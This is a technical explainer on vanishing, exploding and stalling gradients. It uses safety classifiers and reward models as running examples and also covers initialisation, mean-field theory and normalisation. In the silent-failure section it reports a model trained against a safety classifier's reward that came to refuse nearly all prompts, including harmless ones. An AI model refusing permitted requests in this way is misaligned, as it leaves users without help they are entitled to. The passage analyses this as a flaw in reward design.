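# Vanishing, exploding and stalling gradients in the training of classifiers and reward models

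## How classifiers and reward models learn from gradients

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The direction and size of each adjustment come from the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training fails if the gradient shrinks to almost nothing before the network has learned its task (vanishing gradients), grows until the adjustments destroy what the network has already learned (exploding gradients), or carries no information about the task (stalling). All three problems can affect safety classifiers, which flag harmful text, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Developers use both kinds of network to control other AI systems.

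### Weights, loss and backpropagation

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of offsets (biases) and usually applies a simple curved or kinked function, called the activation function. The layer's output, called its hidden state, is the input to the next layer. In a yes-or-no classifier, the last layer produces a number z, called the logit, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability between 0 and 1.

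The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each weight, and the gradient norm is the length of that vector. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. It uses the chain rule, by which the derivative through several steps is the product of the derivatives of the steps. It starts at the loss and works back one layer at a time, reusing each intermediate result.

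Two weights are enough to show it. Let the input be x = 2 and the correct label 1, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.8 and no activation function in between. The hidden value is h = w₁x = 1, the logit is z = w₂h = 0.8, and the probability is σ(0.8) = 0.690. With −ln p as the loss, the network starts at 0.371. Going backwards:

- the derivative with respect to the logit is p − 1 = −0.310;
- the derivative for w₂ is −0.310 × h = −0.310;
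- the derivative for the hidden value is −0.310 × w₂ = −0.248;
- the derivative for w₁ is −0.248 × x = −0.496.

The gradient norm is √(0.310² + 0.496²) = 0.585. Gradient descent multiplies each weight's derivative by the step size η and subtracts the result from the weight. With η = 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.550 and w₂ to 0.831. After this update, the network gives a probability of 0.714 and a loss of 0.337, a small improvement.

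The derivative for w₁ contains w₂ as a factor. In a deep network, the derivative for an early weight contains one such factor (strictly a matrix, the Jacobian) for every later layer. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from this long product.

Real training sets are too large to process in full at every update, so each update uses the average gradient over a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. Most developers also replace the plain update with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of that gradient's square. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the size of a weight's update depends much less on the size of its gradient.

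### A safety classifier

A safety classifier flags harmful or disallowed inputs, outputs or internal states of an AI system, so that the surrounding software can block them or call in a person. Developers usually build one by putting a small new layer, the head, on top of a pretrained language model, the backbone.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes one such classifier, from the start-up Astroware AI. The performance figures are the company's own. The classifier scores a chatbot's response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is still writing. Its backbone is Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model with 24 layers, which produces a final hidden state of 1,024 numbers for each token. The head is one linear layer that converts those numbers into two logits, safe and unsafe, and then into probabilities. The head adds about two thousand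 new weights to the backbone's roughly 800 million existing ones, and training adjusts both.

The loss is cross-entropy. With y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe, and p the predicted probability of unsafe, it is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and 1% gives 4.6. For a sigmoid output, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y, where p is the predicted probability that the label y is 1. The derivative is therefore close to its maximum size of 1 when the model is confidently wrong, and close to 0 when it is confidently right. In the first phase of training, Lenin and colleagues multiplied the loss by five on tokens close to the point where a response turns harmful, so that more of the gradient came from the tokens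 that determine when to flag. That phase ran twice through 478,532 responses in mini-batches of 32, or 29,910 updates.

HaloGuard flags a response as soon as one token's probability reaches 0.975, or two in a row reach 0.70. These thresholds receive no gradient because they are not part of the loss. Lenin and colleagues chose them after training, by a grid search on the benchmarks they report. Choosing the thresholds on half of each benchmark and scoring on the other half lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the reported results seem only slightly optimistic. Moving a threshold can still change those results a good deal without changing what the network has learned.

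### A reward model

People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect these comparisons, train a reward model on them, and then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard reward model as a pretrained language model with a small linear head, which turns the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response into one number. The conventional reward models in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) follow this design. They start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, and add a layer that maps the end-of-response token to a scalar score.

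The training data contain no target scores, only the winner of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model links the two by setting the probability that the preferred response wins at σ(d), where d is the reward difference, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

L = −ln σ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)).

NVIDIA used a scaled variant of this loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula matches this description, since it is cross-entropy with d as the logit and a label that is always 1. Two equal scores give a loss of ln 2 and a slope of −0.5. A pair that the model ranks correctly with d = 5 has a loss of 0.007 and a slope of about −0.007, so the model learns almost nothing more from it. If the model ranks the pair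 wrongly, with d = −5, the slope is −0.993.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and a raw score has no absolute meaning. The same text therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour that results from using it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model against an existing reward model, says that Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

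Developers usually freeze the reward model once it is trained. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for reasoning models, places this stage before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code to reduce verbosity and repetition, leaving more of the limited response length for reasoning. Errors in the reward model can therefore carry over into the later stages.

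### Vanishing, exploding and stalling

A vanishing gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as backpropagation moves from the last layer to the first, so the early layers barely learn. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient, only about a millionth of it reaches the first layer. An exploding gradient grows roughly exponentially in the same direction, which makes the updates destructively large. Both terms describe how the gradient changes from layer to layer, so a large or small gradient norm for the whole network is not enough to diagnose either problem.

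In HaloGuard, a large gradient norm had a different cause. When Lenin and colleagues gave the head the usual small random weights (standard deviation 0.02), the first update had a gradient norm above 500 and the model collapsed to a constant prediction. They attribute this to the size of the backbone's hidden states, whose root-mean-square is about 4.2. Each logit sums over 1,024 hidden-state components, so the logits have a standard deviation of 0.02 × 4.2 × √1024 ≈ 2.7, and the untrained classifier makes confident but arbitrary predictions. To prevent this, they set the head's weights to zero, so training starts at a loss of exactly ln 2.

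Starting the head at zero also makes the backbone's gradient exactly zero at the first step, because the backward pass multiplies by the head's weights on its way into the backbone. This is harmless because the head itself still moves, which gives the backbone a gradient from the second step on. Anyone who measured the layers only at the first step would mistake this for a severe vanishing gradient.

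Training has stalled when it stops improving well short of a solution because its updates carry almost no useful signal, whatever the cause. Causes include vanishing gradients and saturation, where an activation function or a loss has gone flat. It can be hard to tell from a summary whether a run has stalled. For example, *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, reports a reward model with a frozen one-billion-parameter backbone and a trainable head of about a million weights. After three passes over 8,000 pairs, it ranked 60–61% of those same pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. That accuracy could mean that the head stalled, or that the frozen features or the preference labels did not allow much more.

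Training that converges also ends with a small gradient, but in this case it is small because the loss has little left to correct. In overfitting, the network memorises details of its training set, so the training loss keeps falling while performance on new examples gets worse. The gradient may look normal throughout. Overfitting is the reason most developers train a reward model for a single pass over the data, as Lambert notes.

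### Four runs with the same gradient norm

Suppose four runs each train a 20-layer classifier on data that is half unsafe, and each now logs a gradient norm of 0.001.

| Run | Training loss | Outputs across a batch | First layer's gradient norm relative to the last layer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | 0.01 | near 0 or 1, almost all correct | about a half |
| Vanishing gradient | 0.45 | spread out, loosely tied to the labels | about a millionth |
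| Saturated loss | 0.30 (squared error) | near 0 or 1, 30% wrong | about a half |
| Constant output | 0.69 | 0.5 for every input | uninformative, both near zero |

The training loss already sets the converged run apart. It does not say what is wrong with the others.

In the run with the vanishing gradient, the early layers hardly changed. Training the last layers has by now reduced the loss as far as it can with those early layers, so the gradients of the last layers are small too. Measuring the gradient norm of each layer separately reveals the problem.

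The saturated run used squared error, (p − y)², on a sigmoid output. The derivative with respect to the logit is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), and the factor p(1 − p) is tiny wherever the output is confident, even when it is wrong. For an unsafe example with a logit of −8, the derivative is −0.0007, whereas cross-entropy would give −0.9997. Detecting this problem requires checking individual examples for large errors with near-zero derivatives. The Bradley–Terry loss is flat only where the model already ranks the pair correctly.

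In the run with constant outputs, the loss on each example still has a slope of magnitude 0.5 with respect to the logit. Safe examples push the logit down and unsafe ones push it up, so if the final hidden state is the same for every input, the gradients cancel in the average. The quickest way to detect this is to measure the spread of the outputs across different inputs, which is zero in this run.

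Even the converged run has only been shown to fit its own training data. Held-out examples would show whether it has overfitted, but not what it has learned. The constant run can also have high accuracy. If 90% of the examples are safe, a classifier that gives every input a 10% chance of being unsafe is right 90% of the time.

### Silent failure

A silent failure is a training run that ends without an error and with acceptable headline metrics, although the model has not learned what its developers intended. The gradients may have vanished or stalled, or they may have worked properly on a loss that the model could lower in an unintended way.

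HaloGuard's first training phase produced a guard that relied on the prompt to judge the response. It averaged an F1 of 72.8 on six benchmarks (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught), slightly above the 70.5 of Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B, which is ten times larger. Lenin and colleagues then tested it on 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, a response that turns harmful partway through and a safe response. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe one alone. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Almost 98% of the unsafe responses in its training data were harmful from the first token, so gradient descent could lower the loss by using the prompt alone.

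An early attempt at a fix failed in the opposite direction, raising the matched-pair score to 88% but the benchmark F1 by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues attribute this partly to the paired responses coming from different language models, whose writing styles revealed the answer.

Such failures matter more in a model that screens another model's responses, because operators use it so that people need not read every response, and nobody is alerted when it misses a harmful one. They also matter more in a model that supplies the reward for training another, because the policy is updated thousands of times toward whatever scores well. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team at Alibaba trained a small language model with their safety classifier's verdict as the only reward. In the mode without visible reasoning, the share of responses that a separate judge rated safe rose from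 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful (2,000 of 2,210), so many refusals were appropriate, but if the rate covers the whole set, the model also refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts. The fault lay in the design of the reward rather than in any gradient, since a refusal is safe. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and the share of safe responses was 86.5%.

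The Qwen Team could see the problem because they measured refusals separately. Researchers who don't suspect a flaw in their reward model have no such measurement to warn them, and comparing several policies trained on that model may not help. Every policy run in *OR Else* used the same frozen reward head, which had 60–61% accuracy, so its errors were common to all the runs.

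## How depth, initialisation and activation functions set gradient size

The size of the gradient that reaches the first layers depends on the product of the later layers' Jacobians. Depth sets the number of Jacobians in that product, while the initial weights and the activation function set their size at the start of training.

### The product of Jacobians

Layer l takes the previous layer's output xₗ₋₁, computes hₗ = Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ and applies the activation function φ to each component, so that xₗ = φ(hₗ). Let δₗ be the gradient of the loss with respect to hₗ. A small change in hₗ reaches the next layer in two steps: the activation function multiplies each component of the change by its slope φ′ at that point, and the matrix Wₗ₊₁ then mixes the components. The Jacobian for both steps together is Wₗ₊₁Dₗ, where Dₗ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes. Backpropagation multiplies by the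 transpose of this matrix:

δₗ = DₗWₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁.

In a 20-layer network, repeating this step from the last layer to the first gives

δ₁ = (D₁W₂ᵀ)(D₂W₃ᵀ) … (D₁₉W₂₀ᵀ) δ₂₀.

For a single example, the norm of the gradient for layer l's weights is the length of the backpropagated error δₗ times the length of the layer's input xₗ₋₁. The gradient can therefore be small because either vector is short.

If each Jacobian typically multiplies the length of δ by 0.9, then 100 of them multiply it by 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. With a typical factor of 1.1, they multiply it by about 14,000. A difference of about a fifth in the factor per layer therefore changes the gradient after 100 layers by a factor of about 500 million.

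"Typical" is needed because a matrix can change the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply any vector's length.

### When gradients must vanish and when they may explode

Researchers first encountered this product in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Backpropagation treats a recurrent network that reads 100 words as a 100-layer network whose layers share one weight matrix. Sepp Hochreiter identified the vanishing gradient in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed it in 1994, with a proof for a single hidden unit. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the proof to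 many units.

Their proof limits how much each Jacobian can lengthen a vector. The limit is a factor of sγ, where s is the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix and γ is the steepest slope of the activation function. If sγ is below 1, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as (sγ)ᵏ over k steps, so s < 1/γ is sufficient for vanishing. Gradients can therefore explode only if s > 1/γ. The threshold 1/γ is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid.

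Passing the threshold is necessary for an explosion but does not guarantee one. For example, if a single tanh unit has a recurrent weight of 2 and its output stays near 0.84, the slope of tanh there is 0.3. Each step then multiplies the gradient by 0.6, leaving about 8 × 10⁻¹² of it after 50 steps. A small enough weight matrix therefore guarantees that gradients vanish, but they can also vanish when the matrix is large.

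Pascanu and colleagues state the condition using the largest eigenvalue, although their proof bounds the norm of the matrix, which is its largest singular value. *Learning Over Long Time Lags* (2016), a review of recurrent networks, gives the version with the singular value. The two values can differ greatly. If both rows of a matrix are (2, −2), its only eigenvalue is 0, and in a linear network it would reduce the gradient to 0 in two steps. But if the first unit has a slope of 1 and the second is in a flat region, with a slope of 0, the gradient can double at every step.

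In a recurrent network, the gradient is a sum of contributions, one for each earlier time step, and only those from distant steps vanish. The gradient norm for the whole network can therefore look normal while the network learns only short-range patterns.

Pascanu and colleagues also relate gradient size to the behaviour of the hidden state. When gradients vanish, the state is settling toward the same end point from anywhere nearby, so an early change has no lasting effect. Gradients explode when the state is close to the boundary between two end points, where a tiny change determines which one it reaches. A penalty on large weights can prevent explosions, but it does so by keeping the network in the regime where the effect of past inputs fades exponentially fast.

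Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (1997) was an early solution to this conflict. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, the network has connections with a fixed weight of 1, which neither shrink nor amplify the gradients that pass along them. Skip connections apply a similar idea across layers.

### Activation functions

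The sigmoid's slope is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which peaks at 1/4 when h = 0. If every weight matrix has a largest singular value of 1, then 20 sigmoid layers multiply the gradient's norm by at most (1/4)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹². Larger weights could make up for this, but they push h away from zero, where the slope is smaller (only 0.018 at h = 4).

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, 0.42 at h = 1 and 0.07 at h = 2. A tanh network can therefore pass a gradient back almost undiminished if most of its units stay close to zero, where tanh is nearly a straight line.

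ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs max(0, h). Its slope is 1 for positive h and 0 for negative h, so an active unit passes the gradient on unchanged and an inactive one blocks it. With random initial weights, about half the units are inactive for any given input. This is harmless because other inputs activate other units.

A ReLU unit is dead if it is inactive for every training example. Suppose a unit has one input x between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0. If a single oversized update moves the bias to −0.6, the unit's pre-activation h is −0.1 or lower for every input. The ReLU's slope is then 0 on every example, so the weight and bias receive no gradient from the loss, and the unit can recover only if earlier layers change enough to push x above 1.2. An exploding gradient early in training can therefore leave units dead even if the loss later comes down.

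Leaky ReLU avoids a gradient of exactly zero by giving the negative side a small slope, such as 0.01. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that in earlier experiments this had a negligible effect on accuracy. When He and colleagues let the network learn the negative slopes instead, the error of a 14-layer image classifier fell from 33.8% to 32.6%. The learned slopes were often far above 0.01, so the gain may come from a more flexible activation function rather than from fewer dead units.

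Most current transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input h by the probability that a standard normal variable is below h. Its slope is 0.5 at zero, peaks at about 1.13 and is about −0.01 at h = −3. A GELU unit with a slightly negative input still receives some gradient, but at h = −6 the slope is below a ten-millionth in size, which is effectively zero.

SwiGLU, which the Llama models use, computes two linear functions of the input, passes one of them through h·σ(h), and multiplies the results. The derivative with respect to either factor contains the other factor, so it has no fixed upper limit. Pascanu's sufficient condition for vanishing gradients requires such a limit, so it cannot be used for SwiGLU.

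### Choosing the initial weights

Developers who train a network from scratch draw its weights at random, and the variance of that draw sets the typical factor per layer. Consider one component h = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with n independent weights of mean zero. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

Var(h) = n · Var(w) · E[x²],

where E stands for the average. If the activation function is a straight line with slope 1 and the biases are zero, E[x²] is the variance of the previous layer's h. Each layer then multiplies the variance by n · Var(w), and the variance stays constant if Var(w) = 1/n.

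The backward pass gives the same result, with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs. Glorot and Bengio, who published this derivation in 2010, averaged the two numbers to get a variance of 2/(inputs + outputs). For layers of equal width, this is again 1/n.

ReLU changes the calculation because it sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so that E[x²] is only half the previous variance. He and colleagues therefore obtained

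Var(hₗ) = ½ · n · Var(w) · Var(hₗ₋₁),

which stays constant if Var(w) = 2/n. The factor of one half also appears on the way back, where the slope is 1 for half the units and 0 for the others. When neighbouring layers differ in width, the forward and backward rules differ slightly. He and colleagues found that either one is enough, because the mismatches largely cancel over the depth of the network.

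If a developer uses Glorot and Bengio's weight variance of 1/n with ReLU, the signal's variance halves at every layer, so its typical size shrinks by a factor of √2. After 50 layers, the typical size is 2⁻²⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original value.

δ shrinks in the same way as it passes back through the network. Early layers therefore have a large input but a tiny δ, and the reverse is true of late layers. In a network of constant width, the product of the two, which sets the size of the weight gradient, is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its normal size in every layer. Comparing the weight gradients of the first and last layers would not reveal the problem, but checking the sizes of the hidden states would. The last layer's bias still gets a full-size gradient, because that gradient does not depend on the layer's input. A classifier can therefore still learn what share of the examples is unsafe, and it will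 then predict that share for every input.

He and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A 22-layer ReLU network learned with both rules but started to improve earlier with 2/n. A 30-layer network learned with 2/n but stalled completely with 1/n, and its gradients diminished. By the calculation above, 1/n shrinks the signal about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30. The two networks also differed in width and filter size, so these numbers show only roughly where training fails. A fixed standard deviation of 0.01, then common, would shrink the gradient about 17,000-fold in a network with ten convolutional layers, and developers had reported trouble with such networks.

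Better initialisation made the 30-layer network trainable, but its error was still higher than the 14-layer network's (38.6% compared with 33.8%). For the 14-layer network, the choice between the two rules changed the error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update, can hide this kind of stall because it keeps the total gradient above zero. He et al. suggest checking whether weight decay accounts for all of the gradient.

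*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out a weakness in the derivation. The variances are averages over all the networks that the random draw could have produced, so they need not describe any single network. In an extreme case, a chain has ten ReLU layers with one unit each, a positive input, no biases and a weight variance of 2. The average squared signal stays constant, as the rule predicts. But each weight has an even chance of being negative, which turns its unit off, so only one chain in 1,024 passes any signal. The average stays constant because the surviving chains multiply the squared signal by 1,024 on average, and that figure depends on a few chains with unusually large weights. With normally distributed weights, a typical surviving chain shrinks the signal. Wide layers avoid this because thousands of weights average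 out within a single network.

### How deep a signal survives

A network also has to keep different inputs apart, and the variance of a single input gives no information about that. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed pairs of inputs through random networks. They assumed very wide layers, with a weight variance of v/n and a bias variance of u. In such a layer, the components of h follow a normal distribution with mean zero, so the variance q is enough to describe them. From one layer to the next, q changes to

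v · E[φ(√q · z)²] + u,

where z is a standard normal variable. This approach is known as mean-field theory, after a method in physics that replaces many interacting parts by their average effect. For tanh, q often settles at a fixed value Q within about four layers. The quantity that then matters is

χ = v · E[φ′(√Q · z)²],

the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small change in its input.

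If χ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until they are indistinguishable in the last layers. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where even nearly identical inputs drift apart. In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed that χ also multiplies the average squared length of δ at every layer during backpropagation. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase, and keep their size only if χ = 1.

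Both initialisation rules satisfy χ = 1. With no biases and a linear activation function, χ = v, so the weight variance must be 1/n. With ReLU, the squared slope is 1 half the time, so χ = v/2 and the variance must be 2/n.

In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs shrinks like e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ is the depth scale. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, whichever dataset or optimiser they used.

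| χ | Gradient norm left after 100 layers | Depth scale ξ (layers) | Greatest trainable depth, about 6ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.00003 | 4.7 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 9.5 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | about 100 | about 600 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The first row is the earlier case of a typical factor of 0.9, since χ refers to squared lengths and 0.9² = 0.81.

At a depth of 6ξ, the gradient norm has fallen only about 20-fold, which a larger step size could offset, but the difference between two inputs has fallen about 400-fold. This suggests that training fails because the network loses the information that separates its inputs. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this idea with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. In their theory, the gradient can keep its size under dropout, but the random switching adds differences unrelated to the inputs, so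 ξ is finite for every choice of initial weights. With only 1% of the units switched off, the greatest trainable depth fell to about 100 layers, in line with the predicted ξ. Deeper networks stalled even with gradients of normal size, because those gradients carried too little information about the inputs.

Schoenholz and colleagues found the factor of 6 by experiment and do not explain it. The factor also fails for ReLU. With ReLU, Glorot and Bengio's variance gives χ = ½, so 6ξ is about nine layers, yet He and colleagues trained a 22-layer network with that variance. Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their theory because its output has no upper limit, so q may never settle at a fixed value.

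### Dynamical isometry and the 10,000-layer network

A network can have an average squared stretch of 1 and still stretch some directions far more than others. If its input has 1,000 directions, it could multiply the squared length by 1,000 in one of them and by zero in all the others. The average would still be 1, but almost every gradient would vanish.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, therefore calculated all the singular values of the Jacobian from a network's input to its output. They use the term dynamical isometry for the case in which all of them are close to 1. Their formulas for networks with χ = 1 give the following for a depth of 200 layers:

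- ReLU with independent, normally distributed weights has a largest singular value of about 33.
- ReLU with orthogonal weight matrices, which by themselves preserve every length, still reaches about 23, because half the units are inactive.
- Hard tanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside, can stay at about 1.6 with orthogonal matrices. This requires all but about one unit in 200 to be on the straight part.

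Deep ReLU networks cannot achieve isometry with either kind of weights. Deep networks with tanh-like activations can, if the weight matrices are orthogonal and the signals are small enough to keep the network nearly linear.

In their main experiment, Pennington and colleagues trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. All had χ = 1, and each used the best step size found in a search. The tanh network closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network. The ranking was the same with plain gradient descent, momentum, RMSProp and Adam, so even Adam did not compensate for a Jacobian that shrank most directions to nearly zero.

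Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, in which each unit applies a filter to a small patch of the previous layer. They compared two 4,000-layer networks on MNIST with the same weight variance and χ = 1. The network with orthogonal filters reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 updates, while the one with normally distributed weights was still below 60% after 90,000.

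On CIFAR-10, a 2,048-layer network with orthogonal filters fitted its training images perfectly but classified only about 70% of the test images correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low test accuracy to spatial detail fading with depth, which happens when the initial weights are spread evenly over each filter. They instead placed an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. With this initialisation, they trained a 10,000-layer network without skip connections or normalisation layers to 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

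The depth itself brought no benefit. A 50-layer network reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, although part of its lead comes from working on images at full resolution. Xiao and colleagues report that test accuracy stops improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Their result is strong evidence that poorly chosen initial weights, rather than depth itself, make very deep plain networks untrainable.

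### Transformers and pretrained backbones

All of these results assume wide layers and independent random weights, as does the mean-field literature in general (*Deep Learning Theory Review*, 2019). The width assumption is the lesser concern, because Poole and colleagues' predictions matched individual simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer, and the hidden states of HaloGuard's backbone have 1,024 components.

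Assuming that the weights are independent is a bigger problem, because training destroys that independence by updating them all in response to the same data. Pennington and colleagues followed the singular values of their tanh networks during training and found that isometry lasted for a while and then decayed. The networks that started closest to perfect isometry did not keep it best. Networks that started slightly away from it learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy.

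Recent theory describes how signals propagate through transformers at initialisation, but not after training. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how the Jacobian grows with depth in two designs. In the common design, which normalises the input of each block, it grows as a power of the depth. If tanh-like functions replace the normalisation, it grows as a stretched exponential, which is faster than any power but slower than a true exponential. Alekseev uses this difference to explain why designs without normalisation can be more sensitive to initialisation and need careful tuning. The predictions matched measurements in deep vision transformers. However, Alekseev assumes that every token can attend to every other, whereas in most chat models a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Two failure modes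 of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) also presents a theory of signal propagation at initialisation.

A safety classifier or reward model usually starts from pretrained weights. The variance of a trained matrix's entries is a poor guide to how the matrix affects a gradient. For example, a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and independent entries of variance 1/1,024 has a largest singular value of about 2. If every row is instead a copy of the first or its negative, with the same variance, the largest singular value is 32 and all the others are zero. Trained matrices lie somewhere between these extremes. Rescaling them to He's variance would change what the backbone computes and might not improve the gradients.

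Only the head has new weights, and the rules can mislead even there. HaloGuard collapsed when the head's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, and the 1/n rule would have set it higher still, at 1/√1024 ≈ 0.031. Because that rule preserves the size of the head's input, the logits would have had a standard deviation of about 4.2 instead of 2.7, making the untrained classifier even more confident. Preserving the signal makes sense in the middle of a network, but a new output layer should start with small outputs, so that its predictions are uncertain. He et al. similarly departed from their own rule in their last layer, where they used a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of about 0.02 because large input values could otherwise have overflowed the output.

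The backward recursion still applies, because the chain rule holds for any weights. Once the head's weights have moved away from zero, a developer can run one backward pass on real examples and compare the length of the gradient with respect to the hidden state at each layer. This measures the backbone's product of Jacobians on those examples without assuming anything about how the weights were produced.

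## Skip connections and normalisation layers

Good initial weights control the product of Jacobians only at the start of training. Most current networks therefore also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state. The two work best together, because skip connections without normalisation can make gradients explode, as can batch normalisation without skip connections.

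### The direct path

A residual network consists of blocks of one or more layers. Each block adds its output to its input:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁).

The Jacobian of the block is I + Jₗ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and Jₗ is the Jacobian of Fₗ. For two blocks, the product is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

With L blocks, the product expands into 2ᴸ terms, one of which is always I. This is the direct path, which carries the gradient from the last block to the first without shrinking it. Suppose a network has 20 layers of one unit, each with a derivative of 0.1. Without skip connections, the gradient shrinks to 10⁻²⁰ of its original size, but with one around each layer, each factor becomes 1.1 and the gradient grows to about 6.7 times its original size.

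The other terms can still cancel the direct path. If each derivative were −0.9, each factor would be 0.1 and the gradient would vanish. Random initial weights make this unlikely, but they make the gradient explode instead. If each block is a ReLU layer with a weight variance of 2/n, then Jₗ preserves the average squared length of the gradient, and I + Jₗ doubles it. After 50 blocks, the gradient norm is about 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million times larger. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) derives this growth and reports observing it in residual networks without normalisation.

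### Batch, layer and RMS normalisation

Batch normalisation treats each unit separately. It takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the unit's values h across the mini-batch and replaces each value by

g · (h − m)/s + b,

where the gain g and the shift b are learned. In practice a small constant keeps s away from zero. After training, fixed averages collected during training replace m and s.

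Layer normalisation uses the same formula, but m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the d components of a single hidden state. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root-mean-square, so component xᵢ becomes

gᵢ · xᵢ/r, with r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

Transformers use layer or RMS normalisation, which normalise each token separately. With batch normalisation, a reward model's score for one response would depend on the other responses in the mini-batch during training.

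For RMS normalisation with all gains at 1, the Jacobian is (I − uuᵀ)/r, where u is x scaled to length 1. The factor 1/r shrinks the gradient when the hidden state is large and enlarges it when small. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient that points along x, because changing the length of x does not change the output. Layer normalisation also removes the part that would shift all components equally. With 1,024 components, losing one or two directions usually matters little, so the main effect is the division by r. Batch normalisation divides by s and removes the corresponding two directions from the vector of one unit's gradients across the mini-batch.

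Doubling the weights just before a normalisation layer leaves the layer's output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights. Larger weights therefore get smaller gradients, which steadies training. Combined with weight decay, however, the same property can cause loss spikes.

### How batch normalisation can make gradients explode

Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, conjectured that it might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that, in wide networks with random weights and no skip connections, it instead makes gradients explode with depth for every common activation function. Changing the variance of the weights cannot prevent this, because the normalisation cancels any change in their size.

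For ReLU and large mini-batches, the squared gradient norm grows by a factor of π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467 per layer, so the norm itself grows by about 1.21. A short calculation gives the same figure:

- After normalisation, the input to each ReLU is roughly a standard normal variable, and the squared slope of the ReLU is 1/2 on average.
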